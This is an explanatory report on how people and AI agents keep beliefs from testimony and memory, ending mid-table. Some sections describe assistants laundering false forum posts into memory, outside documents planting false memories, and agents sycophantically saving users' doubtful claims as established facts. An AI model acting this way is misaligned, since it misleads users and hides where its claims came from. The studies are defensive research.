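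Among students who knew that their evidence was worthless, the two groups who had read different patterns remained 37 points apart, compared with 53 points among students who still trusted the evidence. Both groups should have averaged close to 19.4, the average for ten other students who saw no evidence. More than half of the gap remained on each of the experiment's three measures.

Anderson and colleagues think that writing the explanation was part of the cause. A second experiment supported this by comparing students who wrote one with students who did not. Someone who has worked out why bold people make good firefighters has an argument that doesn't mention the two men, so it still holds without them. In the experiments with suicide notes, Ross and colleagues found that participants generally dropped their mistaken views of themselves if the experimenters also described how such beliefs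 persist.

### Using a cause that someone has withdrawn

People can keep relying on a retracted claim even when they remember the retraction, which is known as the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet had caused it, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers could recall the correction, yet they still used the cylinders to explain why the fire was so intense, or suggested that the insurer might refuse to pay because of negligence.

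The effect appeared even when the correction came immediately, so readers must sometimes draw new conclusions from a cause they know to be false, rather than just failing to revise earlier ones. The correction left the fire unexplained, and later research found that supplying a replacement cause weakens the effect, though often without removing it. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found the same for a detailed warning about the effect.

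*The continued influence effect and situation models*, discussed earlier, tested whether readers include a false claim in their mental picture of events, which psychologists call a situation model. Its 435 participants read that a waterworks had closed because of dead fish in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Another later said that there was no evidence of this and that the company had met all standards. Each reporter was either a journalist, presented with an example of their accurate past work, or a blogger, presented with an example of their misleading past work.

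After each of the two statements, the readers answered nine questions about why things had happened and what might follow. Half learned about each reporter just before the statement, and the rest only after answering the questions. All then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*, before rating claims, for example that the company should take responsibility.

The table shows how strongly each reporter's credibility affected later agreement with the accusation. The figures are standardised effects, so 0 means no effect and a negative figure means less agreement.

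| | Readers learned about the reporter before the statement | Readers learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser was credible | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| The person retracting was credible | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Readers who learned about the reporters late still had the information well before the final ratings, but it made no reliable difference to those ratings. Before they learned this, they had believed the accusation about as much as people who knew it came from a credible journalist.

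The experiment didn't check whether readers still remembered the late descriptions after 45 minutes, so they may have forgotten them. The nine questions may also have made late information look weaker than it usually is. By answering them, readers explained the story to themselves before they knew whom they were trusting, and Anderson and colleagues found that people who explain a claim are more likely to keep believing it.

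Among readers who learned about the reporters early, the picture they had formed before the retraction predicted their final ratings about as well as the one they formed after it. The retraction seems to have produced a second version of events without erasing the first. Software can erase an entry completely, but this won't help if the agent has already saved conclusions drawn from it.

### Whether a belief may outlive its reasons

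The philosopher Gilbert Harman took a more charitable view of belief perseverance in *Change in View* (1986). He thought the experiments showed that people don't keep track of which beliefs depend on which others, so they can't tell when new information undermines an old belief. A student who still thinks bold people make good firefighters may no longer connect that opinion with the two invented cases.

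Harman also argued that people shouldn't try to keep track of their justifications for their beliefs. As Richard Feldman (1989) explains in a review of Harman's book, if people had to give up every belief whose original justification they had forgotten, they would have to abandon most of what they believe, which is implausible. Memorising every justification in future would fill a limited mind with information it seldom needs. Harman's principle of clutter avoidance is that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". He concluded that people may keep a belief without remembering why they formed it, and should give it up only if they positively believe that their reasons were bad. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) challenges the principle of clutter avoidance.

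This defense applies to someone who has forgotten what a belief rests on, but not to someone who knows the evidence was invented and keeps the belief anyway. The firefighter experiment can't show how many students had forgotten and how many knew.

Feldman objects that Harman has left out a third possibility, in which a person loses one justification and acquires another. Feldman couldn't remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right, and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. That gave him a current reason to believe it. He thinks he would not be justified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had no forecast in mind and no similar record of being right.

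An agent could judge an unsourced entry by how often entries of that kind have been right. If the tile shop's agent has stored the owner's address without recording where it came from, and such entries have nearly always been right, the agent can reasonably use it. An unsourced entry about next week's stock is probably less reliable because it is a prediction.

### Recording what each belief depends on

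In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a program that records the reasons for each belief and updates the beliefs when the reasons change, which Harman thought people shouldn't attempt. It is usually called a truth maintenance system, though it doesn't check whether the beliefs are true. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), Doyle explains how it works and defends it against Harman and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors.

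The program stores each reason in the form

$$(I, O, c),$$

which means that it must accept the belief $c$ if it accepts everything in the list $I$ and nothing in the list $O$. A premise, which the program accepts without further support, has two empty lists. Suppose that the tile shop's agent has three beliefs:

- $A$: the Lisbon supplier ships within five days.
- $B$: a parcel from Lisbon takes three days to arrive.
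- $C$: tiles ordered today will arrive within eight days.

The first comes from the supplier's website and the second from the carrier, so both are premises. The agent worked out the third from the other two. The program therefore holds three reasons:

$$(\varnothing, \varnothing, A), \qquad (\varnothing, \varnothing, B), \qquad (\{A,B\}, \varnothing, C).$$

Now the supplier withdraws its promise, and the agent deletes the first reason. Nothing else supports $A$, so the program stops accepting it. The only reason for $C$ requires $A$, so the program drops $C$ too but keeps $B$. It no longer accepts that the tiles will arrive within eight days, but it hasn't concluded that they will arrive late. If recent deliveries had given it a separate reason for $C$, it would have kept $C$.

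The program also requires every belief to trace back to premises without going in a circle. An agent needs this rule if it mistakes its own old guesses for independent evidence. Suppose the agent had once reasoned backwards that, because tiles arrive within eight days and three of those are transit, the supplier must ship within five. This adds the reason $(\{B,C\}, \varnothing, A)$. When the website's promise disappears, $A$'s remaining reason depends on $C$, and $C$'s reason depends on $A$, so the program rejects both.

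The second list, $O$, handles exceptions. With the reason $(\varnothing, \{\text{someone has challenged } A\}, A)$, the program accepts $A$ until someone challenges it. Doyle points out that this is Harman's own policy of keeping a belief until there is a special reason to drop it. So a program can record its reasons and still keep beliefs it can't prove. A designer can use the strict rule for shipping times and the lenient one for the owner's address.

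Doyle accepts that this program is a poor model of human memory, but he sees no reason why useful software should copy human psychology. People may prefer a system that reasons differently from them if it helps them do better.

A language model's conclusions seldom follow strictly from a short list of premises, which creates a difficulty the original program didn't have. A model might base a delivery estimate on six past orders, a holiday calendar and a remark by the owner. Losing one of these should usually weaken the estimate rather than remove it. The memory software could flag the estimate and have the model redo it from the remaining evidence. This requires a record of what the model used, and agents in the earlier shared-memory benchmark often didn't declare what they had used.

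### Cheap storage and limited attention

Gärdenfors made the clutter argument in economic terms. In a passage that Doyle quotes, he wrote that "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He thought the benefits were much smaller, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

A machine needs far fewer resources to store a reason than to think about it. Suppose the tile shop's agent has 10,000 entries, each with the 500-word passage it came from. The passages total five million words, or roughly 30 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Copying them all into the context window for every question would be slow and expensive, if they fitted at all, and the irrelevant ones could distract the model. But to make a decision, the agent may need only the passages behind five entries, or 2,500 words.

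An ordinary program can follow the links between beliefs without using the model's attention. Doyle estimates that when reasons have no exceptions, the time needed to update the beliefs grows at worst with the cube of their number, and is typically much less. Exceptions can make the worst-case time exponential. He also argues that Gärdenfors's preferred method, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant one should be to give them up, would require at least as much computation if the ranking contained the same information as the reasons.

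So the clutter argument is a reason to limit what an agent reads at any one time, but little reason to delete its evidence. Privacy may be a better reason to delete some of it. Gärdenfors's other premise is also doubtful for agents, because many of the facts they store, such as prices, stock levels and meeting rooms, change often, and the justifications for them expire even if nobody withdraws them.

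### Outdated notes that look new

A truth maintenance system reacts when something removes a premise. Most outdated claims don't come with a retraction, since a supplier that has become slower is unlikely to write to its customers about it. An agent can at least estimate how quickly each kind of fact goes out of date. If facts of one kind change at random, once every $\tau$ months on average, the probability that one of them is unchanged after $t$ months is

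$$P(\text{unchanged}) = e^{-t/\tau}.$$

If shipping times change once a year on average, a six-month-old entry has a 61% chance of not having changed. If addresses change once every ten years on average, a six-month-old address has a 95% chance. The agent should check the shipping time before making a promise to a customer, but it can probably rely on the address.

To apply such a rule, an agent has to know how old its information is, and a wrong date can do more damage than no date. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this in *The Memory Trust Gap* with four small Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). In one scenario, a calendar shows that a meeting is in Room B, while a stored note says Room A. Under the instructions, the calendar is authoritative, and without the note the models chose the right room at least 98% of the time.

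The researchers then made the outdated note increasingly convincing, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

| Model size (parameters) | Plain outdated note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

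The largest model always ignored the plain note and always followed the most convincing one. Hu and Ramachandran varied four features separately to find out which mattered. Dating the note later than the current record increased reliance on it by 52 and 56 percentage points in the two larger models, and by 26 and 15 in the two smaller ones. An official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points at any model size. Removing the label that identified the text as notes added 23 to 39 points.

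Models relied on the note much more once it was even one day newer than the calendar entry, and a larger gap made little further difference. The larger models were also better at reading the dates, so they probably followed the note because they understood its date.

Outside the experiment, trusting the more recent source would often be sensible. If a calendar entry dates from Monday and a note from Tuesday says the meeting has moved, most people would go to the new room. The models were wrong only because the calendar was always right and the note's date, which they had no means of checking, was misleading.

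Memory software can easily make an old claim look new by accident. Suppose that an agent read in March that the Lisbon supplier ships in five days, and consolidates its notes in November. If the software puts November's date on the rewritten entry, it will look newer than an October page that lists ten days. Each entry should therefore record at least when the agent obtained the evidence and when the software last rewrote the entry. The agent should use the evidence date to decide which claim is more current.

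Hu and Ramachandran also compared three ways of presenting a conflict between outdated and current information. The models received both items unmarked, both items with their sources and dates, or only the current item after the researchers had removed the outdated one. The table shows how often the models chose correctly.

| Model size (parameters) | Both items, unmarked | Both, with source and date | Outdated item removed |
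|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Including sources and dates helped every model, and the larger ones most. Removing the outdated item worked even better, but that requires knowing which item is outdated, as the researchers did in this experiment. A real agent could let an ordinary program choose where a clear rule exists, such as always preferring the live calendar to a stored note about a room. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse, perhaps because the misleading note was the newest item.

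Recent dates also strongly influenced two Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the weakness isn't limited to Qwen. It isn't limited to memory either, since the three smaller Qwen models followed the wrong information more often when the researchers presented it as a document than when they presented it as a memory. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and they differ in more than size, so the trend from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters doesn't show how a leading model would behave. But a false date can still mislead a model that reads accurately. Hu and Ramachandran also cite STALE, a benchmark that tests whether agents act on memories that are no longer valid, on which the best model scored only 55.2%.

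In another part of the study, the outdated note was the only information available, and the Qwen models followed it 92–100% of the time. This is weak evidence about their judgement, since they had no information suggesting that the note was wrong. When memory held both the old value and the correct one, the two smaller models chose the old value half the time, and the two larger ones almost never did.

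### Checking a lesson against the original evidence

Agents also store lessons from their own earlier work, such as which steps completed a task. These lessons resemble the students' theories about firefighters. The agent sees one attempt and learns only whether it succeeded, so it has to guess which of its many actions caused the result. It may keep that guess after it has lost the record of the attempt.

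Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied what happens when the lessons in an agent's memory are wrong. They collected 355 cases in which an agent with one of five kinds of memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed attempt with a successful one, found where they diverged, and judged the cause.

| Cause of the failure | Number | Share |
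|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong entry | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a valid entry where it did not hold | 41 | 12% |
| It misused a valid entry | 45 | 13% |
| It followed one entry and missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to any entry | 171 | 48% |

The first four causes account for 52% of the failures. In one failure, the agent had to examine an object by lamplight in a simulated house. A stored rule said that the task ended once the object was beside the lit lamp. The record of the attempt that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, so it stopped too early.

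The 52% figure describes the failures, and doesn't mean that memory was harmful overall. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, and when Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. This variation probably explains some of the 171 failures with no link to memory. A language model judged the causes of the failures, and it could only go by the reasoning that the agent had written down.

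Lee and colleagues then built a memory called WikiTrace, which keeps the evidence for each lesson. The agent starts with a list of short lessons, each stating what to do, when it applies, and whether it came from a success or a failure. Each lesson links to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed and to the complete record. The agent has instructions to open these when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson, or comes from a failed attempt.

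They compared this with an agent with the same lessons but no links, on eight sets of tasks including household chores, science experiments and customer service. "New failures" in the table are failures on tasks the agent usually solved without memory.

| | Average score | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

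The lessons alone produced most of the improvement in the average score. The links added 3.2 points and halved the failures that the judge attributed to wrong or misapplied lessons, from 26 to 13. The agent with links scored highest on all eight sets of tasks. With a second language model, tested on three of the sets, the links added only 1.8 points.

Some of this benefit may come from the instructions rather than the evidence. Only the agent with links was told when to question a lesson, and it did better than the other agent even in attempts where it opened none of them. In those attempts it also reported using 19–28% fewer lessons, so it may have become more selective. Giving both agents the same advice to be sceptical would separate the two explanations.

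Some results still suggest that the evidence itself helped. In three of the simulated environments, a language model judged that opening an old attempt changed the agent's plan 43% of the time, most often because the agent revised a lesson. The agent with links outscored the agent without them by 8.3 points when the old attempt changed its plan, and by 4.4 points when it didn't. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent had hit an obstacle and looked for a specific fact. In a crafting game, for example, one lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with links opened the successful attempt, saw that the procedure worked, and used it, while the agent without links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

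These results also bear on the clutter argument. The agent opened the old records in only 22% of attempts at the easiest tasks in those environments and 44% at the hardest. Overall, each task cost 1.17 times as much as with the lessons alone. The agent could keep all its evidence because it rarely had to read it. However, WikiTrace put every lesson in the agent's first message. A memory with many thousands of entries would need a search step, which could miss the one lesson that contradicts the rest.

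An agent can use a saved copy of a source to check whether it misread the source, but not whether the claim is still true. Suppose a tile shop's agent saved a supplier's page in March, when the page promised delivery in five days. If the supplier now takes ten, the agent can only find out by visiting the page again or looking at recent deliveries. Each memory entry should therefore link to both the saved copy and the live source, so that the agent can check the copy when it doubts its reading and the live source when the claim may be out of date.

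## What personal assistants save from their reading and their users

Most of the experiments described so far tested one stage of an agent's memory, such as how software rewrites a claim or whether a model follows an old note. Two studies from 2026 followed claims from when an assistant first read them to its answers in a later conversation. In one, the assistants read false posts while their users were away, and in the other, the users themselves made doubtful claims.

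### Reading in the background

OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal assistant that can read its owner's email, use the web and remember things between conversations. A timer wakes the assistant at regular intervals to check for anything that needs attention, and OpenClaw's developers called this check a heartbeat. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a weakness in this design. The heartbeat ran in the same session as the owner's conversation, so whatever the assistant read in the background entered the same context window as the owner's messages. The chat did not display this material, and the owner saw nothing from the check unless the assistant found something urgent.

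When an owner asks an assistant to look something up, the answer often comes with a link, so the owner can judge the source. After a heartbeat, the owner may not know that the assistant has read anything. Suppose the tile shop's agent, working in the background, reads a forum post saying that the Lisbon supplier ships in five days. That evening, after discussing invoices with the agent, the owner asks it to save what it learned today. The agent may save the shipping time next to its notes on the invoices, in the same style, without mentioning the forum.

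The session contained a record of the page, at least until the software trimmed older material to save space, but nothing made the assistant copy that record into its notes. Zhang and colleagues call the result "source laundering" because the assistant later presents a stranger's claim as its own knowledge.

### From a forum post to a later answer

To test this safely, the researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and comment. They ran five assistants on Claude Haiku 4.5, with personalities ranging from bold to skeptical. Nine false posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, or cited academic papers that don't exist. The posts contained no hidden commands.

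In the first test, an assistant read one post during a heartbeat, and its user immediately asked a related question. Either a moderator or an ordinary member wrote the post, and the comments below it either all agreed or included some doubt. When a moderator wrote the post and every comment agreed, the bold assistant gave a misleading answer in 61% of runs and the skeptical one in 17%. The average across all five assistants was 47%.

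Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the moderator's status. A comment expressing doubt sharply reduced the effect even when a moderator had written the post, while unanimous comments preserved much of the effect even when an ordinary member had written it. It was sensible for the assistants to pay attention to the doubter, but they wrongly treated agreement as evidence without knowing whether the commenters knew anything about the subject or were even different people. They needed to check the commenters' competence and where their claims came from. People also neglect such checks when several articles cite the same expert.

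Giving the assistants a web search tool barely helped, reducing the average from 47% to 44%. The tool was optional, and some assistants still trusted the post after searching.

The second test examined whether false claims reached lasting memory. After the heartbeat and some ordinary conversation, the user either asked the assistant, in one of four ways, to save its notes or didn't ask. The researchers then started a new session and asked the related question. The third test was the same, except that the false post was one of 20. The table shows how often the assistants saved the false claim and how often it misled them in the new session, without web search.

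| What the user asked for | One post: saved | One post: misled later | One false post in 20: saved | One false post in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| To jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| To save what it had learned that day | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| To save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| To review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

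The highest figures therefore come from runs in which an assistant read a single false post and then received a very explicit request to save. With a more realistic mix of posts, assistants saved the false claim in 9–29% of runs after a request. Each percentage seems to come from 45 runs, one for each combination of assistant and post, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

Assistants that had saved nothing were never misled in a new session, which suggests that the notes caused the later mistakes. Once an assistant had saved a false claim after the most explicit request, the claim misled it about 83% of the time in the second test and 62% in the third.

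The assistants did no source monitoring when they saved their notes. A user who asks for a record of the day probably means the conversation, and can't tell the assistant to leave out a post they have never heard of. In the new session, the assistants also did not ask what the note was based on. Web search helped more here than in the first test, reducing the highest rate from 76% to 42%. This may be because the new session contained the claim without all the approving comments.

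All five assistants used the same small model, which is now well behind the best ones, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would be misled.

### What OpenClaw has changed since

Zhang and colleagues tested the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. Later versions include a fix, proposed on 16 February, that deletes heartbeats from the session's record if they turned up nothing to report. The researchers argue that the main problem remains, because the assistant still reads outside material in the context it uses for conversation.

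OpenClaw's later *v2026.8.1* release notes announce a memory that uses each new entry's origin to decide what the assistant may do with it. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* lists four origins: the owner, the agent's own conclusions from what the owner said, untrusted outside material, and system instructions. The software stores this label separately from the text, so text from a web page can't gain the owner's authority by including a false claim that the owner wrote it.

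After the assistant reads a web page, the software treats everything the assistant writes as untrusted until the user's next message. The automatic process that selects lasting notes excludes untrusted material and anything from a heartbeat session. The assistant can still find untrusted notes by searching, but they come with a warning. This resembles the validation step that Ding and colleagues found missing from most research on agent memory.

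This protection still has gaps. It depends on tools declaring that their results came from the network, and older notes keep their existing classification. OpenClaw's *Provenance* page adds that tools with the necessary access can still write to the memory files directly, and that the system is not immune to every attack. Deliberate attacks are a concern because *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that outside documents could plant false memories that changed what assistants did in later conversations.

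The shared session also remains the default. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs have replaced heartbeats, but the standard check still runs in the assistant's main conversation, normally every 30 minutes, unless the owner chooses a separate session. A false post read during a check could therefore still influence an answer before the assistant saves anything.

It may also still reach lasting memory if the user asks the assistant to save a note, such as the day's lessons. The assistant's writing is marked untrusted only until the user's next message, and that request counts as one. Repeating the three tests on the new version would show whether this happens.

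Even a perfect record of origin would only show who made a claim. OpenClaw gives the owner's messages its most trusted label, whether they are about the owner's taste in music or about medicine.

### Saving a user's doubtful claim

Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Earlier sections described models giving in to a user within one conversation. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested whether agents also save the user's claim and rely on it later. They call this behavior persistent sycophancy.

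Each of their 1,600 tasks began with a conversation in which a user made a doubtful claim over five messages. The researchers then deleted the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so the claim could carry over only through the agent's notes. They used 100 claims and presented each in four ways: as an opinion, a note the user had written, a fact about the situation, or a procedure for future work. They also varied when the claim appeared. Sixteen models did the tasks in both OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes-Agent.

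Agents saved the claim in 20–73% of runs with Hermes-Agent and 10–54% with OpenClaw, depending on the model. A language model then judged whether the later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact, or extended it. The table shows the average failure rate across these four measures.

| Runs | Claim not saved | Claim saved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| Later questions on a different subject | 17.8% | 43.4% |
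| Newest models in four families | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| Earlier models in those families | 47.3% | 75.9% |

The newest models failed much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Saving a claim still more than doubled the newest models' failure rate, although the increase in percentage points was slightly smaller than for the earlier models.

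Agents may be more likely to save claims they find convincing, which would produce a gap even if the notes had no effect. Comparing runs of the same task reduces this problem, and the gap was still 28.4 points in that comparison. The scoring is a more serious concern because the judging model could see the agent's saved notes, and its instructions defined sycophancy as repeating or endorsing what was in them. The model may have been more likely to find a failure when the claim was in a note, which would exaggerate the gap.

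### Where the checks were missing

An agent could first check the claim during the original conversation. Agents that challenged it went on to fail 21.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those that agreed to remember or apply it. The user might have been sincere in every case, so the agent needed to consider the user's competence on the subject and compare the claim with what it already knew.

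Agents seemed to respond instead to how settled the claim sounded. With Hermes-Agent, they saved a claim in 74% of runs when the user presented it as a written note, but in 23% when the user presented it as an opinion. OpenClaw agents saved it in 77% of runs when it was presented as a procedure and 7% when it was presented as an opinion. The claim itself was the same each time, so the versions that sounded more settled gave no better reason to believe it.

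The agent should next have checked the claim when it wrote its note. In 38.8% of all runs, it recorded the claim as more established than the user had presented it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a stable preference or a background fact. In 25.0%, it left out that the claim came from the user or was uncertain. In both cases, the agent failed to preserve the claim's epistemic standing, as memory software did in Kwon's experiments.

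The agent also needed to check whether the note applied to later questions. After it saved a note, it failed more often, even on questions about another subject. Recording the claim's scope might have helped, because an accurate note about one subject can be irrelevant to another.

Mao and colleagues tested several corrections with one model, MiniMax-M3. In Hermes-Agent, the model failed on 36.3% of same-subject tasks without a correction. It failed on 33.6% when the user took back the claim in conversation, and on 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete its note. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in memory after such requests, so the improvement can't have come mainly from deletion. The agent may have reworded its notes or added the correction to them.

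Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified worked best, reducing failures to 27.8%. But the researchers didn't measure whether the agent also stopped using correct notes. When Kwon ordered agents to distrust a note, they escalated even the decisions they would have got right by following it.

The researchers also tried to stop the agent from saving the claim. With Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction reduced saves from 22.8% of runs to 14.2% and failures from 35.3% to 29.3%. The figures imply that this model failed about 23 percentage points more often after a save, so avoiding roughly nine saves per 100 runs should have prevented about two failures, but the instruction prevented six. Better notes may explain part of the difference, since the agent also exaggerated the claim's standing less often.

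### What a user is well placed to know

In one task, the user runs a business helping people organise their homes. The user says it is never right to discard belongings and that people should catalogue and keep everything, and calls this method Sentimental Archiving. The agent records that the user prefers this method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a guide for new clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

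The note was accurate, because people usually know best what they prefer. The user's preference was much weaker evidence that the method would help someone with a cluttered room, but the agent treated it as proof of that too.

Still, the agent may not have failed. The user owned the business and may have wanted the guide to teach its method. The agent could have written it that way while telling the user that professional organisers generally advise otherwise. Half of the benchmark's claims have a similar problem, because they concern social disputes from an online forum and the researchers treated the most popular comment as the right answer. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

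An agent can avoid much of this confusion by separating what users are entitled to decide from what they merely believe. The tile shop's owner might say all of the following:

| What the owner says | Why the agent might rely on it | What the agent could save |
|---|---|---|
| "I like short replies." | She knows her own preferences | Keep replies to the owner short |
| "Order from Lisbon first." | The decision is hers | The owner's instruction: order from Lisbon first |
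| "My last order took ten days." | She was there, though she may misremember | The owner reports that her last order took ten days |
| "Lisbon tiles never crack in frost." | She may have no way of knowing | The owner believes this; not checked |

OpenClaw now keeps a separate file for the user's preferences. Its *User model* page recommends writing each preference as an instruction, for example to prefer concise progress updates. Lasting facts about other matters go in a different file, according to its *USER template*. Instructions suit preferences because the agent doesn't need to weigh evidence before sending a shorter reply. The same format would be harmful for the claim about frost, because "Always recommend Lisbon tiles for outdoor use" doesn't show that the claim began as the owner's guess.

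A single sentence can contain both an instruction and a factual claim. If the owner says, "Order from Lisbon first, because their tiles never crack in frost", the agent should follow the instruction but save the reason as an unchecked claim linked to the instruction. If a customer's Lisbon tiles later crack in frost, the agent can tell the owner that her reason is in doubt and let her decide whether to keep the instruction.

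## What the cases share and what an agent can do differently

People and agents often make the same mistakes with testimony. Both may recognise the more reliable source but not follow it, or count one report several times. The causes usually differ, so copying the human remedy isn't always right. The table lists each of the main human mechanisms, its counterpart in an agent's memory, and whether a designer should copy, replace or drop the mechanism.

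| Human mechanism | How it fails | Agent counterpart | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering who has been right before | People may know a source's record but not use it | Counts of right and wrong claims for each source and topic | Copy, and show the record with the claim |
| Allowing for a speaker's interests | Children may mistake kindness for knowledge | A note of what the source stands to gain | Copy, but rate competence and benevolence separately |
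| Comparing a claim with existing beliefs | A wrong belief keeps out true claims | A search for entries that agree or conflict | Copy, but keep the reports that fail |
| Judging demeanour | People detect lies little better than chance | Trust in confident wording and unverified credentials | Drop |
| Treating familiarity as a sign of truth | One person's repetition sounds like wide agreement | Counting the entries that agree | Drop, and count separate origins |
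| Working out a source from what a memory is like | People choose the source that seems plausible | Asking the model where a note came from | Replace with a record made on receipt |
| Remembering a reason for doubt | It fades, or no longer comes to mind with the claim | A warning stored apart from the claim | Replace with a field in the same entry |
| Keeping a conclusion without its reasons | The belief outlasts its evidence | An inference saved as a plain sentence | Replace with links to the evidence |

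Agents should copy the human ways of judging a source or a claim but replace the human ways of remembering, since software can remember exactly. The case for replacing memory is stronger, because a database that stores a source with each claim will still have that source next year. Copying human judgment is less certain to work. In the experiment with two observers, some models used a track record that the researchers had put in the prompt, but the researchers didn't test an agent that compiled such records itself over months.

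### Where the comparison breaks

Someone who has decided to disregard a rumour may still think of it whenever the subject comes up, but a program can keep a rejected memory from ever reaching a language model. *DreamBench-SWE*, a 2026 benchmark for software agents, describes a retrieval step that does this. Ordinary code gives a score of minus infinity to any entry that has expired, concerns a different project or has a newer replacement, so the entry isn't retrieved even if it closely matches the question.

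An agent can also keep an exact copy of what it read and query the source again later. But it is often worse than a person at knowing who is speaking. People recognise voices and faces, and a neighbour who lies to them still lives nearby afterwards. A login can show the tile shop's agent that a message came from the owner's account, but not who wrote an email she pastes into it. Online sources can also change their names. The operator of a review site with a bad record can easily open another, so a track record is useful only when it belongs to an identity that is hard to replace, such as the carrier's authenticated data feed.

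Copies of an agent may also share their errors. If five people each misjudge a claim 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But five copies of one model reading the same page may all make the same mistake, in which case asking five is no better than asking one. Li and colleagues cite research in which panels of language-model judges erred together. A page that misleads one shop's assistant could mislead the assistant at every shop that uses the same software.

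### Updating on testimony

An agent can combine reports with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

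Let $H$ be the claim that the Lisbon supplier ships in five days. Before reading anything about this supplier, the agent gives $H$ a probability of 0.4, perhaps because four in ten of the shop's suppliers ship that fast. The supplier's page would say "five days" with probability 0.9 if $H$ were true, and with probability 0.6 even if $H$ were false, because a short shipping time attracts customers. The shop's delivery records are four times as probable if $H$ is true as if it is false.

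| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 2:3 | 0.40 |
| Supplier's page | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Delivery records | 4 | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| Owner repeats the page, counted correctly | 1 | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| Owner repeats the page, counted as new evidence | 1.5 | 6:1 | 0.86 |

The owner's report adds nothing if she is only repeating the page, since she would say the same thing whether or not the page was right. The agent can multiply the ratios for the page and the delivery records only if the records don't come from the page.

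Often the agent won't know where the owner got her figure. Suppose there is a 75% chance that she is repeating the page and a 25% chance that she is speaking from experience. In the second case, she would say "five days" with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19,$$

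which raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.83. If the agent asks and she says she knows from experience, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 0.94. This assumes that she isn't remembering the same deliveries that are already in the records.

This method's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the ratios. If the page would say "five days" with probability 0.8 when the claim is false, instead of 0.6, the page and the records together give 0.75. If that probability is only 0.3, they give 0.89. An agent should therefore treat 0.80 as a rough figure. The calculation still shows which evidence matters, and here the delivery records matter much more than the advertisement.

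### When an entry is good enough to use

Whether 0.80 is high enough depends on what the agent wants to do. Suppose that relying on the claim gains the shop $b$ if it is true and costs $c$ if it is false, compared with not relying on it. If the claim has probability $p$, relying on it pays on average when

$$pb - (1-p)c > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

The table applies this to four uses of the same entry, with invented amounts.

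| Use of the claim | Gain $b$ | Loss $c$ | Threshold | Rely on it at 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reply that the owner will check | €2 | €1 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Timing of the next stock order | €20 | €30 | 0.60 | Yes |
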